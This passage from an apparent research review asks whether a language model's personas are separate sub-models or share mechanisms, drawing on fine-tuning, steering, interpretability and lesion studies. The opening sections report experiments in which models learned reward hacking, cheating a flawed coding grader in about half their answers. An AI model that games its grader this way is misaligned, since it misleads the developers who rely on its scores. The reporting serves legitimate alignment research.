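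In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied habits across a wider range of characters. They fine-tuned Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B on four habits, including mentioning goblins, flattering the user and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded). For each habit, they trained a separate copy of each model under each of 15 system prompts, 120 copies in all, and tested every copy under the other prompts as well.

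Some habits learned under one prompt spread widely to other prompts, while others hardly spread. After Qwen3 4B learned to mention goblins under a "helpful assistant" prompt, it did so in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. Reward hacking learned under the same prompt was about as common under other prompts (69.5%) as under the original (69.0%). But goblin mentions learned under a "Playful Mentor" prompt were about 62 percentage points more common under that prompt than under others.

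Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to how close each prompt's persona is to the model's default persona. They compared the model's average internal states under each prompt before any fine-tuning, and found that habits spread less when the training persona was further from the default. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. They suggest that a default persona influences the model's behaviour in every context, with local personas on top, so that training near the default changes the shared part while training far from it changes something local.

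Their activation patching results fit this account. In the fine-tuned models, they replaced internal states with those from before fine-tuning. Narrow habits depended more on the states at the system prompt, and broad habits more on those at the standard tokens that introduce every reply. These results locate the habits at token positions but don't identify separate weights for them.

The researchers could make the same habit broad or narrow. When they penalised changes to Qwen's answers under its default prompt, it learned to mention goblins in 61.0% of answers under the training prompt but only 4.5% under other prompts. Training can make a habit depend on the prompt, so a narrow habit is not evidence that the persona already had its own sub-model.

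A related experiment produced stronger evidence that personas share weights. Zhao and colleagues rewarded Qwen3 4B for solving coding problems under a "Programmer" prompt, using a grader that the model could cheat. The model cheated in 49.8% of its answers. When they also penalised changes under the default prompt, cheating under the Programmer prompt fell to 0.2%, though nothing directly penalised it there. If the two personas had separate weights, protecting one should not have stopped the other from learning to cheat. The researchers think the penalty made cheating so rare that the model was seldom rewarded for it.

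OpenAI accidentally produced the same kind of spread. A reward used in training ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality favoured answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* (2026) reports that this personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. OpenAI said the reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), but the habit also appeared in others.

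This isn't a clean test of shared weights. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports many goblins and gremlins in the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, a later model that never had the Nerdy personality. Those examples could have taught the habit directly to any persona, whether or not it shared weights with the Nerdy one.

Which layers developers train also affects how far a habit spreads. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) compared how often fine-tuned models showed a behaviour in the subject they were trained on and in other subjects, as in emergent misalignment. After a standard transformation of the rates, results from Qwen and Llama models of different sizes fell close to the same straight line. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line. Training only the later layers made the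 line shallower for unsafe behaviour, so models still learned the behaviour in the original subject but showed it less in others. This agrees with the steering experiments, in which persona directions worked best in the middle layers.

### Adding and subtracting traits

A trait adapter is a small set of weight changes that strengthens or weakens one trait. If ΔW₁ and ΔW₂ are the changes for two traits, developers can combine them as

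W + αΔW₁ + βΔW₂

and adjust α and β like two dials. In 2026, researchers trained ten adapters for Llama 3.1 8B, one to raise and one to lower each of the "Big Five" personality traits that psychologists use. Doubling an adapter strengthened its effect, and a negative α reversed it. When they combined an adapter for low conscientiousness with one for high extraversion, each trait ended up close to where its own adapter had put it. The dials weren't fully independent, however, and turning up several at once reduced the model's accuracy on knowledge questions. Even a control adapter, trained to leave all five traits alone, changed the model's behaviour.

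*PERSONA* (2026) does similar arithmetic on the same five traits by scaling, adding and subtracting directions in the model's activations, without changing any weights. Ye and colleagues also mixed two masks, taking 70% from introversion and 30% from thinking. The introversion–extraversion score moved from 5–9 to 8–6, and the thinking–feeling score from 8–12 to 10–10. These results support the idea that a persona is a combination of traits.

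The arithmetic doesn't show what happens after the traits are set. The adapters still worked when the researchers reduced each matrix's change to a rank-one term, uvᵀ, which adds the direction u in proportion to how well the input matches v. If that match is about the same for most text, the adapter does nearly the same thing as steering, which fits all three hypotheses. A more revealing test would be to apply an extraversion adapter trained on the Assistant to a model with a very different persona. The researchers list this among their open questions.

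## Why internal evidence can fit more than one explanation

The three coin machines were easy to tell apart once opened, because their builder knew what each number was for. The parts of a trained network aren't labeled with their functions, so researchers have to propose what a part does and then test the proposal. Several incompatible proposals can pass the same test.

### Many explanations for one small network

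In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether the usual tests single out one explanation of a network. They used networks small enough for a computer to check every possibility. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

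There is more than one way to compute XOR. The formula "(A or B) and not (A and B)" uses the inputs jointly, while "(A and not B) or (B and not A)" has one part for each case in which the answer is 1. The two formulas always give the same answer, but the second looks more like a pair of sub-models.

The researchers deleted parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 remaining circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then found an average of 535.8 consistent ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates.

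They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, and there were 159 such matches in total.

This second search relies on interchange intervention accuracy. A researcher patches a chosen internal state from one run of the network into another, then makes the matching change to the candidate algorithm's intermediate value. The accuracy is the share of patches after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. For the writers from 1900 and 2020, it would be the share of result patches that produced answers like "Iran".

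When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that starts with algorithms. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Language models are far larger than these networks but also learn far more tasks, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

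The counts probably exaggerate the problem. A circuit qualified if it could compute XOR with the rest of the network deleted, which is the same weak standard that a persona mask meets. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, so the test is easy to pass. Still, a perfect score did not identify the network's algorithm, even with only six hidden neurons.

### Maps that are too flexible

Researchers rarely expect one neuron to represent one variable. They usually apply a map that expresses the network's state in new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates between runs, and convert the result back. In most studies the map is linear, much like a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function.

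Under certain assumptions, some map provably gives a perfect score for any algorithm and any network that solve the same task. The two main assumptions are that each layer keeps enough information to recover the input and that each layer has some state that leads to each possible answer. The map can then, in effect, recover both inputs, compute the algorithm's answer, and select a state that makes the network produce it.

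This also happens in practice, even in networks that cannot do the task. One task was to decide whether two pairs of items are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or differ in both. Non-linear maps reached over 80% interchange accuracy on randomly initialised networks, which had learned nothing. Another task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave some milk to", where the missing word is "Mary". Here the maps scored almost perfectly on untrained Pythia language models. Someone could probably use maps like these to find a module for each of thirty personas in a randomly initialised network.

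Linear maps were more informative. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, their scores rose roughly in step with the model's own ability during training. But the maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, and Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn the pattern into a formal argument for linear maps. Testing on new material also helps. A learned map's accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from its training data.

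### Patches that use dormant pathways

A linear map can also be misleading. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example with three hidden units. For an input x, the units hold x, 0 and x. The output is the third unit plus twice the second, so it equals x. The first unit has no connection to the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is always 0 in normal use but would affect the output if changed.

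For the inputs 1 and 5, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Suppose a researcher patches from the second run into the first along the direction midway between the first two units. The state becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Overwriting the stored input would also produce 5, but here the third unit, which carries the input to the output, still holds 1.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small on the Mary and John task. They used an optimiser to search for a direction that, when patched, would make the model treat the two names as if they had swapped positions. The figures below show what share of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed, on average. A figure above 100% means the average preference switched to the wrong name.

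| What the researchers patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect came from a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, and patching the whole layer had no such effect. In the residual stream, all three patches gave similar results, as expected if the direction carries information that the model uses.

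Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They show that a correct result can also fail the check. In the three-unit network, the third unit clearly carries the signal, but removing the disconnected part of its direction shrinks the patch's effect by 80%. They add that the MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They also object that a direction Makelov and colleagues fitted to a single pair of facts in another experiment is unlikely to work for other facts.

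The check is not reliable by itself, and a patch that rarely changes the answer is weak evidence. But Makelov and colleagues are right that a patch can change behaviour through a route the model doesn't normally use. This matters a great deal to anyone asking how a model produces its personas, because they want to know what the model does without intervention.

Ordinary methods also carry this risk. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that common interventions often push a network into states it never reaches naturally. Suppose its natural states fill a circle of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from a state at the right-hand edge and the second from a state at the top gives a point 1.41r from the centre, outside the circle. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it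 can mislead researchers if it activates a hidden pathway.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to measure how often this happens. The pathways stayed inactive on every normal test prompt. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", optimised patches readily activated them, and when the pathways drove individual neurons outside their usual range, 81% to 100% of successful patches worked mainly through the hidden pathways. The distance between a patched state and the natural ones did not help identify these cases.

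Liu and Chen's test limits later neurons to their normal range and measures how much of the patch's effect disappears. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on abnormal activity. The figure was about 30% in one test on Qwen2.5-7B, where the researchers barred the optimiser from using the direction that normally carries the information. The test often misses pathways in which each neuron stays within its usual range and only the combination is unusual, so the low figures don't rule those out.

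This affects some of the evidence on personas and languages more than the rest. Steering a model at several times a feature's normal strength pushes it far from its natural states. The basic translation patches copied whole states from real runs, without an optimiser, so they were much less likely to activate a dormant pathway.

### Comparing methods without describing them

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) respond to these problems by asking whether two networks use the same method, without trying to identify the method. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This definition requires fixing in advance which maps between networks and interpretations are allowed, because unrestricted maps would make everything equivalent.

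One test of whether two networks use the same method makes variants of each network by altering components that don't affect the behaviour under study. It then checks whether a network's internal states resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other network. If the networks use the same method, the variant and the other network should each be the closer match about equally often, which gives a score near 1. If the variant is always the closer match, the score is 0.

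Sun and Toneva tried this on six known algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They used 100 transformers for each algorithm, and the average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the two groups. The test therefore detected broad similarities as well as exact matches.

Researchers could adapt this to compare how one model answers as a child and as a professor. A high score would not prove that the two personas share parts, because two separate copies of the same algorithm would also score highly. The subnetworks that Havasi and colleagues trained, for example, all learned the same task but were still separate. Researchers would therefore need to test both whether the personas use the same method and whether damage to one affects the other.

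### Two patients with opposite deficits

Neuropsychologists have argued for decades about evidence from brain damage. A double dissociation occurs when one brain injury impairs one ability but spares another, and a different injury does the reverse. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* (2023) gives the classic example of patients with damage to Broca's area, who have trouble producing speech, and those with damage to Wernicke's area, who have trouble understanding it. Difficulty alone cannot explain both patterns, though it could explain a single patient who lost only the harder of the two abilities.

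Many researchers took double dissociations as proof of separate modules. *Commentary on Thomas* mentions arguments from double dissociations that abstract and concrete nouns have separate modules, and that regular and irregular past tenses have separate brain mechanisms.

Computer models weakened the argument. In *Deep Dyslexia*, Plaut and Shallice (1993) used networks that turn written words into meanings to study a reading disorder in which a patient might read "river" as "ocean". In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) damaged such a network and found that some damage mainly impaired the reading of abstract words and some mainly impaired the reading of concrete words, although the network had no separate component for either.

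The network did have parts with different jobs. Some connections led from spelling to meaning, and others formed a loop that cleaned up the result. Both kinds of word used all the parts, but to different degrees. Malharin and Magnuson (2023) report the effect in a simpler design in *Double dissociations emerge in a "flat" attractor network*.

Two personas could also show a double dissociation while sharing all the same components. Suppose a model plays the Assistant by default and a pirate when the prompt asks for one, and both personas use the same attention heads to read the prompt and the same MLP layers to recall facts. Damaging the heads might ruin the pirate persona, which depends on an instruction many tokens back, but hardly affect the Assistant. Damaging the MLP layers might ruin the Assistant's answers, which are full of facts, but hardly affect the pirate's banter.

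Chance can also produce a double dissociation, in which one deletion hurts one persona more and another deletion hurts the other more. Plaut found that equal amounts of damage could have quite different effects, depending on which connections were damaged. Suppose random deletions change the gap between two personas' test scores with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Among 1,000 deletions, the largest change in each direction would typically be about 10 points. A researcher who reported only those two deletions would appear to have found two modules.

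Chater, a cognitive scientist, concludes that double dissociation, as an abstract principle, cannot reliably reveal cognitive structure, and that researchers need to weigh each case alongside other evidence. A double dissociation larger than chance would produce still shows that two abilities don't depend equally on everything in the system, but the division could be between the abilities themselves or between steps that both use. Looking for dissociations and finding none can be more decisive, because if separate sub-models exist, some deletion should destroy one persona and leave the other intact.

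Researchers who study networks also have advantages over those who study patients, because they can damage exact copies of one network thousands of times, choose precisely what to delete, and restore it afterwards.

### Making the question answerable

The first requirement is to decide what counts as a part before looking for one. A researcher might define the child persona's part as a set of weight pieces whose deletion raises the loss on children's writing by at least 0.5 nats per token, but raises the loss on adults' writing by less than 0.02. Weight pieces are a better unit than neurons here, because separate small networks can use the same neurons. Setting the thresholds in advance matters more than their exact values, because a search through enough subsets will usually find something that looks like a module.

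The maps also need limits. A linear map fitted to some personas and questions should work on new ones, and the same procedure should fail on a randomly initialised network. If it succeeds there, the result reflects the map more than the network.

Controls should match the comparison as closely as possible. The controls for a deletion are random deletions of the same size and a pair of personas whose test questions are equally hard. The control for overlap between masks or circuits is the overlap between two samples from the same persona. The control for a patch is to show that it works within one persona before trying it between two.

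Finally, several tests should agree, preferably ones that fail for different reasons. A patch can activate a dormant pathway, which a deletion avoids because it adds no new signal. A deletion can miss a part that has a backup, but a fine-tuning experiment doesn't require finding the part. Méloux and colleagues likewise suggest trusting an explanation more if it meets several criteria.

The table applies these tests to the three hypotheses. "Excluded" means that the hypothesis cannot produce the result if the controls hold, "strained" means that it needs an extra assumption to produce the result, and "fits" means only that it can produce the result.

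| Result | Separate sub-models | Shared conditioned mechanism | Gated modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output is a mixture | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| A regression recovers the model's estimate of the writer | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Steering or a persona patch changes the voice | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Feature sets or masks for two personas overlap little | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| One deletion mainly harms persona A, and another mainly harms B | Fits | Fits | Fits |
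| An intermediate result from A's run works in B's run | **Excluded** | Fits | Fits, if the trunk computes it |
| The same patch works within A and within B, but not between them | Fits | Strained | Fits, if a module computes it |
| After the model has estimated the writer, no deletion harms one persona much more than the other | **Excluded** | Fits | **Excluded** |
| A fact taught to A is available to B | Strained | Fits | Fits |
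| A fact taught to A is not available to B | Fits | Fits | Fits |

If patching activations from one persona into another fails, that is some evidence against a shared mechanism but doesn't rule it out, because one mechanism could store the same result differently for different personas. This can happen, as when the direction for truth reversed during a roleplay.

No result in the table excludes a shared conditioned mechanism, partly because the hypothesis is so flexible. If g(c, ẑ) can do something completely different for every value of ẑ, it amounts to a set of sub-models. The hypothesis is testable only if researchers specify how much of the computation must be the same for every speaker.

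### Separateness as a matter of degree

The three hypotheses can plausibly be seen as regions on a scale, since gated modules cover a wide range between the other two. On this view, asking which hypothesis is true is like asking whether two languages are "really" separate. It may be better to ask how much two personas share.

One way to measure this is to damage each part of a network in turn and record the harm to each persona. If D_A(c) and D_B(c) are the harm to personas A and B from damaging part c, their sharing score could be

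Σ min(D_A(c), D_B(c)) / Σ max(D_A(c), D_B(c))

where both sums run over all the parts. This is a version of Jaccard overlap that gives more weight to the parts that matter most. It is 0 if every part matters to only one persona, and 1 if every part matters equally to both.

The coin machines show how it would behave. Let two heads in a row stand for persona A and two tails for persona B. Halve each stored number in the prediction step in turn, and count the change in the predicted probability of heads as the harm:

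| Machine | Stored numbers | Sharing score |
|---|---|---|
| Two coin models | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.06 |
| One counter, with the formula 0.2 + 0.6w | 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.31 |
| One counter, with the formula 0.5 + 0.3 × (4^d − 1) / (4^d + 1) | 0.5 and 0.3 | 1.00 |

The score ranks the machines sensibly. But the last two rows describe the same function of the same counter, written in two ways, and their scores differ widely. A graded measure therefore still depends on what counts as a part. Researchers could at least report how the score changes when they divide the network differently.

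In a language model, the score would need a baseline that compares the same persona on two sets of questions. If that baseline were 0.8 and two different personas scored 0.6, half of the apparent separation would come from the change of questions. The score would also have to include tests that delete several parts at once, because other parts can compensate when only one is deleted.

A single score would not show where in the model the sharing happens. Two languages might score highly in the middle layers and poorly near the output, so a score for each layer would be more useful. Scores would also vary between pairs of personas, and might be much lower for a chess commentator and a small child than for a cheerful writer and a gloomy one.

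Even if separateness is a matter of degree, anyone who says that a model contains many separate agents is predicting scores near 0 for most pairs of personas, through most of the network. The scores also matter in practice, because developers could remove a malicious persona without affecting the Assistant if scores were near 0, but the same deletion would damage both if scores were near 1.
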